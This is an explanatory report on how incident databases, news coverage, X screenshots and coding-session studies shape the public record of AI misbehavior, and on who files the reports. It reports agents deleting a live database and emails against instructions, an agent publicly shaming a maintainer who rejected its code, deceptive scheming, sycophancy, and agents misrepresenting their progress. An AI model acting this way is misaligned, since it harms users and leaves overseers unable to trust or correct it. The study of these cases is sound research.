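# Who Reports AI Misbehavior: How Users and Deployment Settings Shape the Public Record

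## What is the public record of AI misbehavior, and how can it be skewed?

AI misbehavior means an AI system acting against the intentions or interests of its user, its developer (the company that built the underlying model) or its deployer (the organization that put the system into use). Examples include a chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts and a coding assistant that deletes files its user told it to leave alone. Conversations with AI systems are mostly private, and the companies that run the systems keep the logs, so outsiders usually learn of a case only when somebody makes it public. The public record consists of incident databases, news stories, social media posts, court papers and the reports developers publish about their own systems.

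A case enters the public record of AI misbehavior when someone notices the misbehavior, is free to talk about it, and finds an audience. People differ a great deal in all three, and the record was not drawn as a sample. Even if every entry is accurate, the record can give a false picture of where misbehavior happens and whom it affects.

### Where the record comes from

Journalists supply much of the public record of AI misbehavior. Between 2024 and 2026 they reported the suicides of several people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes both the news reports and the lawsuits.

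People sometimes report AI misbehavior on social media before the news covers it. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer questions. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the case surfaced first on X. It is one of 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026).

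Developers and outside evaluators also publish information about AI misbehavior. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also disclosed how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a page called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that so far lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention.

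Incident databases gather what the other sources publish. Human editors build the AI Incident Database (AIID) from reports that contributors submit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a typical entry, about a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), in which software clusters news articles and a language model classifies them. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) in AIM.

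Neither database is a list of misbehavior. The AIID's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). A scammer's deepfake video qualifies even though the software did what the scammer wanted. An agent that ignored an instruction but caused no harm may not qualify.

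Entries also don't correspond one-to-one with events. Paeth and colleagues point out that a single fault in a popular chatbot can reach thousands of people, so they want a way to file near-identical cases as variants of a known incident. The AIM entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) rests on press coverage of the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, so this one entry covers almost 700 cases. AIM can also split one event into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

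### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose that the entries were perfect. Their number would still depend on three things at once, which Mengesha and colleagues separate: how much people use the systems (exposure), how often use goes wrong, and how likely a bad case is to be observed and reported. For any group of users,

expected reports = exposure × misbehavior rate × reporting probability.

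Reporting probability is the chance that a case enters the public record once it has happened. The following example and its numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 million | 10 million |
| Misbehavior rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected reports | 5 | 0.2 |

Group B has twice the misbehavior rate and twenty times the cases, but there is about an 82% chance that nobody reports any of them. A reader of the record would therefore most likely see five cases from Group A and none from Group B, and draw the wrong conclusion about both. Knowing how many conversations each group had would help only a little, because five reports from a million conversations fit a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 5% of cases reported as well as they fit a rate of 1 in 200,000 with every case reported.

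Crash counts for self-driving cars can be converted into reasonably informative rates because US regulators require operators to report certain crashes, which should keep the reporting probability fairly steady, and the industry publishes mileage. Reported crashes with injury or property damage rose 1.9-fold, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million (the 2025 figure is partly extrapolated), so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The raw count alone would wrongly suggest that the risk had increased.

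No comparable reporting rule covers chatbot conversations in general. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's percentages to estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The cleaned AIM entries record one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. The ratio of these figures doesn't measure the probability of reporting, because bad replies are far more common than injuries that reach a newspaper, and because the estimate assumes that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the databases would still contain almost none of these conversations.

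Even if many cases go unreported, reports grow as fast as cases when people report the same share each year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption when they prefer trends to absolute numbers, but the share may change. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, AIID counts rise when AI attracts public attention, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. These effects push counts in opposite directions, and the paper offers only a suspicion that underreporting dominates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also describes a lag of days to months between an event and its report, and proposes using search-traffic data to distinguish spikes in attention from spikes in harm.

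Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to control for public attention. They searched X for screenshots or shared links showing the text of exchanges with AI systems, and looked for signs of what they call scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or deployers did not intend. They identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including related behavior such as openly disregarding instructions. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject grew 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. Growth in online discussion alone therefore does not explain the rise. It could have happened because more people gave agents real work, or because those people became more likely to post about what went wrong. The study has no figure for how much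 people used these systems, so it cannot distinguish these explanations from worse behavior.

### Six stages between a case and a database entry

Reporting probability can be broken down further. Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters.

Harm enters the public record only if somebody notices it, which is hardest when the system conceals what it did. METR scores its 44 cases for deception, and 25 of them combine deception with overreach (an agent knowingly going beyond its intended scope). Somebody discovered all 44, so the count leaves out any that stayed hidden.

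Someone then has to attribute the harm to an AI failure. Paeth and colleagues note that this requires judging whether the harm would have occurred without the system's behavior, which even investigators sometimes cannot determine. A user who followed a system's bad advice may blame himself.

*Recording.* A record has to come into being and survive. Device logs may capture too little, or someone may destroy or corrupt them.

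Disclosure requires that a record reach someone who reports it, and many records never do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyze incident reports that developers keep internal. Legal duties to report do not necessarily make the reports public. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities but does not require those reports to be published, and neither does California's 2025 law for the incident reports it requires from frontier developers.

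*Capture.* The report has to get into a database. AIM draws on news articles, and most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so a case without press coverage is unlikely to appear in either. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X instead of the news, but their search returned only posts that matched certain keywords and included an image or a link to a chat.

Each collection's definition of an incident determines which reports count. The AIID files harms that have yet to occur as "issues", separate from incidents. Kumar and colleagues exclude cases in which someone merely talked a model into producing forbidden text, unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which sensibly guards against false alarms but also discards genuine cases with thin evidence.

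A case enters the database only if it passes all six stages, so the pass rates multiply. If half the remaining cases drop out at every stage, only 1 in 64 reaches the database, even though no single stage is especially harsh. Multiplication also magnifies differences between groups. If cases from one group pass each stage 80% of the time and cases from another pass 50% of the time, the first group's cases are 1.6 times as likely to pass any one stage but almost 17 times as likely to pass all six. And if one stage blocks every case, as a confidentiality clause that nobody breaks would, none reach the database, however well the other five stages work.

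### Which cases get through

Mengesha and colleagues describe three profiles of cases, based on their chance of inclusion in the public record. Cases with a high chance are acute, dramatic and clearly about AI, and they either affect vocal, well-resourced English speakers who use consumer products or happen in regulated sectors. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement, and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Cases in the middle leave a record, but attribution or disclosure is difficult, as with algorithmic bias that comes out through litigation. Cases with a low chance involve slow, diffuse harm to marginalized or remote people in unregulated fields, where someone has an incentive to keep quiet. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes certain postcodes until its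 owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern.

Mengesha and colleagues support these profiles with arguments and illustrations, but did not measure a pass rate for any stage or group. Other research teams describe the same skew, mostly in their lists of limitations. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, reports a bias toward large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 child-related incidents, reports a bias toward acute and legally visible events over slow harms such as growing dependency. All of its incidents were reported by journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, never in the child's own words. The agreement between these teams is some evidence of a skew, but they are all reasoning from how the databases collect material. Kumar and colleagues, who searched in English and did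 not code the language or country of their records, call poor coverage of other regions a plausible mechanism that they have not measured.

What they did measure is how far the mix of sources can bend a result. In 336 of their records a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 24% of those involved harm that a real party suffered. Leave out the single largest source, one independent security researcher's website, and the share becomes 31%; leave out the ten largest and it becomes 40%. Fully autonomous systems also looked far more harmful than simple assistants, at 54% against 8%. But most assistant records came from security researchers demonstrating a flaw, which rarely hurts anyone, while many records on autonomous systems came from accidents and attacks in the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, this time across the full catalog,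 the figures came out at 45% and 42%. Some of the underlying cells are tiny, so the adjusted numbers are rough. (The company that employs the team sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

### What a skewed record can prove

One well-documented case in a record of this kind can prove that a behavior occurs, even if the way it came to light was biased. In the highest-scoring incident in *Scheming in the wild*, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh wrote about the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like the agent's behavior. Researchers had previously seen much of this kind of conduct only in experiments, where critics could object that the setup had provoked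 it.

Whether reports prove that a behavior exists depends on the quality of individual cases, so a large total adds less than it seems to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored incidents out of nine and included only those that scored at least five. Of the 698 included, 516 scored five, which means the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. One scored eight and none scored nine. The type of evidence also matters, since shared chat links are hard to fake, unlike screenshots.

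A count of valid, distinct cases also gives a minimum for the true number. In the self-harm example, that minimum is four people in a year, which is nearly useless for judging scale.

The public record cannot show how often a behavior occurs without outside estimates of how many opportunities it had to occur and how likely people are to report it. Aviation incident reporting, the usual model for AI incident reporting, has the same limit. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary reporting system, whose operators state that its reports cannot establish the total frequency of events or a stable trend. The record also cannot be used to rank users, products or companies by risk, because a company that discloses more of its failures will look worse than a competitor that discloses none.

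A lack of reports is even weaker evidence. Two thousand cases in the invented Group B would usually leave no trace in the public record, and an empty search result for a language, workplace or kind of user looks the same whether the systems there behaved well or every case was lost at one of the six stages.

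## Who files the reports that make up the record?

People who witness AI misbehavior rarely report it to an incident database. Both the AIID and AIM mostly depend on a journalist to write about a case first, and the AIID also needs a contributor to submit the article. Social media is more direct, because a user can post a screenshot within minutes and researchers can search for it later.

### A small circle of contributors

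Anyone can submit a report to the AIID through a public web form. By 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), an average of about 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934.

Few submitters sent close to the average of 40 reports. Richards and colleagues analyzed a copy of the database downloaded in March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors, so the people who decide what belongs in the database also submit much of its material. They know the definition of an incident well, which probably keeps the quality of submissions high, but the database's coverage depends on the time and interests of very few people.

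Those interests can show up as patterns in the data. Seven incidents in the 2025 copy concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this focus may come from sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports on government uses of AI. ShotSpotter may fail unusually often, or somebody at the AIID may have been following the story. Kumar and colleagues tested their own registry for dependence on its largest sources by leaving them out. The same test on the AIID's top submitters would show how much of its content depends on them.

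The number of reports on an incident is misleading for a similar reason. The 2025 copy held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, an average of about five each, with a range of 1 to 58. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often sends many of the reports on one incident, so dozens of reports don't necessarily mean that dozens of people were alarmed. One such submitter told them informally that they stop looking when new articles no longer add anything interesting, or when they run out of time. The researchers decided not to treat the number of reports as a measure of public interest.

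Mengesha and colleagues mention contributors who actively look for incidents by setting up keyword alerts, running searches, or using language models and Google Translate to follow the foreign press. These efforts had not changed the database much by early 2025, when almost all of its media reports were still in English. Richards and colleagues believe that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents that the media report.

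Companies file almost none of these reports. The AIID's editors had hoped that developers and deployers would explain their own failures, as happens in cybersecurity, and since 2023 they have tagged reports that contain a response from the company responsible. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with this tag, which covered 48 incidents, and found only five official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other outsiders, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. None of the 163 appeared to have come to the AIID directly from a developer or deployer. Even the five volunteered statements lacked the technical detail that another company would need to avoid the same mistake.

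### News articles that software collects

Nobody submits reports to AIM. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it looks for incidents in "reputable international news outlets". The articles come from Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Once AIM's software is running, reporters and their editors make the main human decisions about what gets into AIM.

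AIM's four-day window can split one event into several entries, especially when the event has a long aftermath. If a newspaper reports a chatbot-related death in March, the family sues in June and a judge rules on the case the following year, AIM could record three incidents for one death. Mengesha and colleagues think the window has a real effect on AIM's counts, because coverage often continues for months or years as the first reports are followed by analysis.

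The AIID did better on the question about chatbots and self-harm. AIM's 77 entries for 2025 reduced to three individual cases, while the AIID had 12 matching entries, six of them individual cases. The two case counts are not strictly comparable because the AIID's six include suicidal thoughts as well as acts. At the AIID, a contributor reads an article and an editor checks it, and this process produced a shorter list with a higher share of individual cases.

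Of the AIID's other six entries, three described safety tests and three were composite stories covering many people at once. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. The AIID total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories: an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. When a database mixes individual cases with broader reports, a statistic published by one company can affect the estimated total far more than all the individual reports combined.

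AIM's numbers also depend on what newsrooms find interesting. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall without AI becoming safer, for example because of a flood of articles about investment or product launches. The same problem affects *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts AIM's data into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage while others recede or come and go. These shares are useful measures of media attention, but a theme can shrink because its cases became rarer, because journalists had already written the story several times, or because another theme grew faster.

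### Screenshots on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X directly instead of relying on newsrooms and contributors. They chose X because many people who use AI at work or care about AI safety are on it, and because users had first reported earlier cases there.

Their collection included only posts that had an image or a chat link, mentioned AI (for example by naming a model or a company), and contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 base terms such as "deceive", "sabotage" and "without permission". The expressions of alarm ranged from "worrying" to "yikes" and included emoji.

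All the base search terms in the paper's appendix are English. The appendix does not include the full list of variations, and the paper mentions no language filter, so the search may have picked up some posts in other languages, plausibly through emoji. A Japanese post that named ChatGPT and included a shocked emoji and a screenshot could have matched, but the search would probably have missed the same post without the emoji. The method strongly favors people who complain in English, though it does not formally exclude others.

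The posts then went through three further steps, in which software made most of the decisions.

| Step | Who or what decided | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | The team's search terms | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A fast, cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring, with a minimum of 5 out of 9 | Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates | Text-matching software, then a review of the larger groups | 698 incidents |

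The first language model, which pre-screened the posts, was instructed to let borderline ones through but still removed about 95% of all posts. Claude then scored the remaining posts under the opposite instruction, to choose the lower score when in doubt, and removed more than 99% of them.

Irrelevant posts scored zero. Posts showing an obvious error or a deliberate attempt to trick the AI scored one, and claims without evidence scored at most two. To reach five, a post needed a transcript or screenshot in which misaligned or covert behavior was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Scores of seven and above required evidence that would worry a skeptical expert.

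To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts, and the team compared nine language models with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, which is good evidence that Claude applied the rubric much as the experts would have. But the team picked the 52 posts, partly to include examples of each behavior, so the test can't show how many genuine cases the keyword search or the pre-screening missed.

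The scoring prompt told Claude to exclude or heavily penalize posts whose author seemed paranoid or conspiratorial, or was acting out a long story about the AI's consciousness. This reasonably guards against counting a user's fantasy as scheming, but it also makes it hard for people whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged to get their own accounts into the data. Other people's accounts can still be included, as with the four posts about ChatGPT reinforcing paranoid delusions that make up one of the 698 incidents.

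The last step removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The team reviewed every group of three or more posts. They describe this review as manual, but the paper's software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review separated some cases that the software had wrongly merged, including six in which Claude deleted different users' data.

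Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one viral case, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, deleted a user's emails. The other 783 posts covered 697 incidents, so at least 611 of the 698 incidents, or almost nine in ten, must rest on one post each. Most incidents are in the data because one person saw something odd, took a screenshot and shared it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that people post transcripts to ask their peers whether a behavior is unusual, or to warn others about it. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who posted. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines themselves and nobody can guarantee that every report is reliable. To protect privacy, they removed usernames and user IDs before examining the posts.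 They do not report how many distinct accounts the posts came from, so a small group of frequent posters could be behind many of the incidents, as a small group of submitters is behind much of the AIID.

### Why the number of incidents rose

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts from the whole period, so a change of scoring model can't explain the rise from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last.

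In a statistical model of the daily counts, the number of incidents grew by about 47% a month. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues controlled for the number of posts on scheming and the number of negative posts on AI, growth fell to roughly 27% a month (the slope fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day), which gives an idea of how much growing interest in the subject contributed.

These controls measure how much people talk about AI, but not how well they document what they see. The share of pre-screened posts that scored at least five rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Agents may have been doing worse things, but users may also have learned to include a clear screenshot of an agent's log, which would push more posts over the threshold even if agents behaved exactly as before. A famous case could encourage this. The agent that shamed a matplotlib maintainer did so in February, within the final month, and anyone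 who followed the story had an example of how to report their own case.

More people were also using agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed over the winter. An agent that can delete files and send emails can act against its user's wishes in many more ways than a chatbot can, and each new user adds opportunities for this to happen. Newer models may also be more inclined to ignore instructions, or they may be just as obedient but trusted with longer and harder tasks. The paper lists all of these as possible causes.

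The study lacks usage data, which would narrow down the possible explanations. If agent sessions had also grown about fivefold, there would be little reason to think agents had become more likely to misbehave. If sessions had only doubled, either the agents or the people reporting on them must have changed.

### Who is missing from the X data

The paper lists several biases in its own data. X's users lean toward technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the data probably overrepresents coding agents and underrepresents consumer chatbots, healthcare, education and government. Professional developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality, and less technical users may not realize that a behavior is worth reporting. Reports also come only from people who have an X account and want to post on it.

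These are sensible guesses about who is missing, but the study can't test them because it has no information on the occupations or countries of the people who posted, or on people who saw something and kept quiet. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate of scheming-related behavior is almost certainly higher than their data suggests, and that nobody can tell how much higher without access to the developers' internal monitoring.

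The AIID held only a small fraction of the incidents found on X. The paper does not give the exact fraction or explain how it matched the two collections. It attributes the gap to the AIID's reliance on news. Scheming incidents tend to be technical, often cause no easily measured harm and lack the human story that attracts journalists.

The AIID's requirement of harm or near harm probably explains part of the gap too, since the X study also counted cases in which an agent merely did something it had been told not to do. Most of the harm the researchers found was minor or easy to reverse, for example by restoring a backup. If someone had submitted all 698 cases to the AIID, its editors would likely have rejected many of them. The small overlap therefore shows that the AIID is a poor place to look for scheming, but not what share of the harmful cases its contributors overlooked.

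### Reddit threads and coding sessions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that Reddit and developer platforms such as GitHub would yield more incidents, but they searched neither. Other researchers have studied Reddit discussions and coding sessions to understand how users experience failures rather than to count incidents.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) used Reddit to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user or agree with them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy fits poorly into the X study, which looked for deception and disobedience, because a sycophantic chatbot may do exactly what its user wants.

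The Reddit users in the study detected sycophancy by methods such as comparing different chatbots' answers or testing whether one chatbot answered consistently. Both methods take effort, and a person would only try them if they already had some doubts. Someone who asks one chatbot for its opinion of a business plan and gets an enthusiastic reply has nothing to compare it with.

The study also found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often seek affirming replies on purpose, as emotional support. Sycophancy can comfort them, and the study argues that its effects are not uniformly negative. But users who wanted affirmation have little reason to complain about it. They may be especially unlikely to describe it as a failure even when the chatbot goes too far, for instance by agreeing that their family is against them.

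*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is about people who give tasks to AI agents. It sorts the agents' failures into categories such as "security circumvention" and "self-evaluation bias" and illustrates them with first-person accounts. In one, a user asked an AI assistant to add features to a piece of software and then, in the same chat, to check its work thoroughly against the requirements. The user had something to report only because they later ran separate tests, which showed that one required feature was missing, that the software ignored another instruction in the specification, and that it accepted invalid input.

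Several of the accounts take place at work, so confidentiality doesn't silence every employee. But many of these people were trying out a tool. One was experimenting with an agent while planning a design, and another was testing the company's own coding agent on a set of known bugs. People who are evaluating a tool expect it to fail and watch for failures, while someone who has relied on it for months may not.

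The people in these studies chose to describe what happened to them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software repositories, looking for points where the developer objected to what the agent was doing. They identified seven recurring forms of failure, including agents that misread the developer's intentions, broke rules, went beyond the task or misrepresented their progress.

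In 90.5% of these episodes, the result was wasted effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage to a system. Few people would post about a failure like that, and hardly any journalists would write about it, so the incidents that become public, such as deleted databases, are probably a poor guide to what usually goes wrong in coding. Because the researchers started from sessions, they also know how much use they examined, unlike the researchers in the X study. Unlike sessions, the issue reports that users file with a software project exist only when someone decides that a problem is worth writing up.

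With Tang and colleagues' method, a developer doesn't have to publish anything but still has to notice the problem. Among episodes whose resolution is visible in the sessions, 91.5% required the user to correct the agent explicitly. If an agent falsely claimed to have run its tests and the developer believed it, the transcript would contain no objection and the method would not count the failure.

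## Are the people who report typical of the people who use AI?

The people who report AI misbehavior are probably more technical than most people who use AI, and those who report it on X are probably more likely to be men. The evidence for both points is indirect because the studies that count incidents on X or in the databases do not record the reporters' age, sex or education. The closest substitute is to compare people who use AI with people who use the platforms where many reports first appear.

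### Who uses AI

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. About half (49%) said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys. About a quarter of adults use them daily. Use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over, and rises with income, from 41% of people in lower-income families to 66% in upper-income ones.

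Men and women now use chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 47%), a narrower gap than in 2024 (39% and 28%), according to Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026). Men are still more likely to use them daily (27%, compared with 20% of women). ChatGPT is equally popular with both sexes, at 44%, but 9% of men use Anthropic's Claude, compared with 4% of women.

ChatGPT's own records show a similar change. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but the gender gap has since narrowed greatly, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyzed consumer use up to July 2025, and its team included OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations.

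People use chatbots for both work and private life. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults said they use them for tasks at work, while 20% of all adults said they use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts conversations rather than people. In Claude's chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

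The newest users differ from the early ones. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose from 58% to 61% among adults under 30 but from 10% to 19% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and finds that its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. If these newcomers are less likely to recognize or publicize misbehavior, reports will grow more slowly than cases as use spreads.

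### Who uses X and Reddit

Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,511 US adults which social media they ever use. 18% said X and 25% said Reddit. The table compares these users with chatbot users, using chatbot figures from Gottfried and colleagues. Its last row compares types of AI use instead of groups of people.

| | People who use AI | Where misbehavior gets noticed | Over-representation? |
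|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Chatbots: 50% of men, 47% of women | X: 23% of men, 14% of women. Reddit: 27% and 23% | Shown for men among X's users, only suggested for people who report there |
| Age | Chatbots: 66% of under-30s, 23% of people 65 and over | X: 31% and 7%. Reddit: 40% and 6% | Suggested for younger people, more strongly on Reddit |
| Income | Chatbots: 41% in the lower tier, 66% in the upper tier | X: 14% under $30,000, 24% from $100,000. Reddit: 16% and 36% | Not apparent on X, suggested for richer people on Reddit |
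| Education | No matching figure | X: 14% with high school or less, 22% of college graduates. Reddit: 12% and 36% | Suggested for graduates |
| Programming | A relatively small share of ChatGPT use, about a sixth of Claude chat and Cowork conversations | Several of the best-known incidents involve coding agents | Suggested for programming |

The difference between men and women on X is the clearest result. Men's more frequent use of chatbots can't explain it, because X's users are more heavily male than even daily chatbot users.

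Chatbot use and X use both decline with age, so a platform with many young users could still be fairly typical of AI users. If every X user also used a chatbot, X users would make up 18/49, or about 37%, of American chatbot users, which is the highest share possible. The same calculation gives a maximum of 47% for adults under 30, 33% for those aged 30 to 49, 40% for those aged 50 to 64, and 30% for people 65 and over. The maximum does not decline steadily with age. It is 46% for men and 30% for women.

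These are upper limits, because some X users never use a chatbot, and the survey percentages have margins of error. Even so, they show that at least three in five American chatbot users aren't on X, which the comparison of averages cannot show. A search of X cannot find these people's first-hand accounts, however good its keywords are. Adding Reddit would reach more people, though Reddit alone reaches at most 51% of chatbot users. It would do little for the oldest group, where the limit is 26%.

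The income groups in the two surveys don't match exactly, because Gottfried and colleagues adjust income for household size and local prices and put the upper tier above about $155,600, while Pew's social media survey uses unadjusted brackets. As far as the figures can be compared, richer people are about 1.6 times as likely as poorer people to use a chatbot and 1.7 times as likely to use X. Because these ratios are so similar, income is a poor first explanation for why the reports on X are unrepresentative.

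The gap by education is much larger on Reddit. Pew does not break down chatbot use by education, so part of this gap may reflect who uses AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in highly paid professional jobs are more likely to use ChatGPT for work, which gives this explanation some support.

These figures describe everyone who uses a platform, including many who only read. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 10% of adults said they visited X daily, about half of those who used it at all. People who post screenshots of AI misbehavior are a small group of X users, and may not have the same mix of ages and sexes as X users overall. The surveys also cover only the United States, while people in other countries use AI and report on it too.

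People who volunteer to answer a survey can differ greatly from AI users as a whole. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their use of Claude. Women made up only 12% of this linked group, while Pew's figures imply that they are roughly 30% of American Claude users. Willingness to answer is only one possible reason for the gap, because Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions during the study period and its users come from many countries.

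About 30% of Anthropic's respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. But the 30% is close to those occupations' share of Claude use, so technical people seem to have answered the survey roughly in proportion to how much they use Claude. Posting a complaint in public is much harder than answering an invitation, and technical people could still be more likely to do it.

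### Coding in ordinary use and in public incidents

Coding agents appear in several of the best-known cases, including the deleted database at Replit and the rejected contribution to matplotlib. Such stories might lead readers to think that most people use AI to program. HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* makes a similar point about headlines on coding tools. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what type of AI comes to mind first, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents.

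The share of AI use that is programming depends on the product and on what researchers count. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming, which they call a relatively small share, falls within the rest. It is far more common among Claude's users. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) matched conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks, and 35% of those on Claude.ai matched computing and mathematical jobs. The June report instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations.

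The drop from 35% to a sixth does not mean that people stopped coding with Claude. A conversation about a software problem can end in an explanation instead of code, and the June figure leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Programmers have also been moving from the chat app to tools that use the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports from the March data that computing tasks' share of API use had grown by 14% since August 2025, while their share of Claude.ai use had fallen by 18%.

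Coding therefore seems to make up a larger share of the public record than of ordinary chatbot use, but the size of the difference is uncertain for two reasons. First, METR's page and the registry by Kumar and colleagues were created to document agent incidents, so the large number of agents in them is not evidence of over-reporting. Second, the X study searched more broadly, but on a platform whose users lean toward technology professionals.

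Coding sessions also offer more opportunities for misbehavior than a typical chat. Anthropic had a classifier rate how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A user who gives only one prompt leaves the system to make more choices alone, has fewer chances to stop it before it goes wrong, and may be less aware of those choices.

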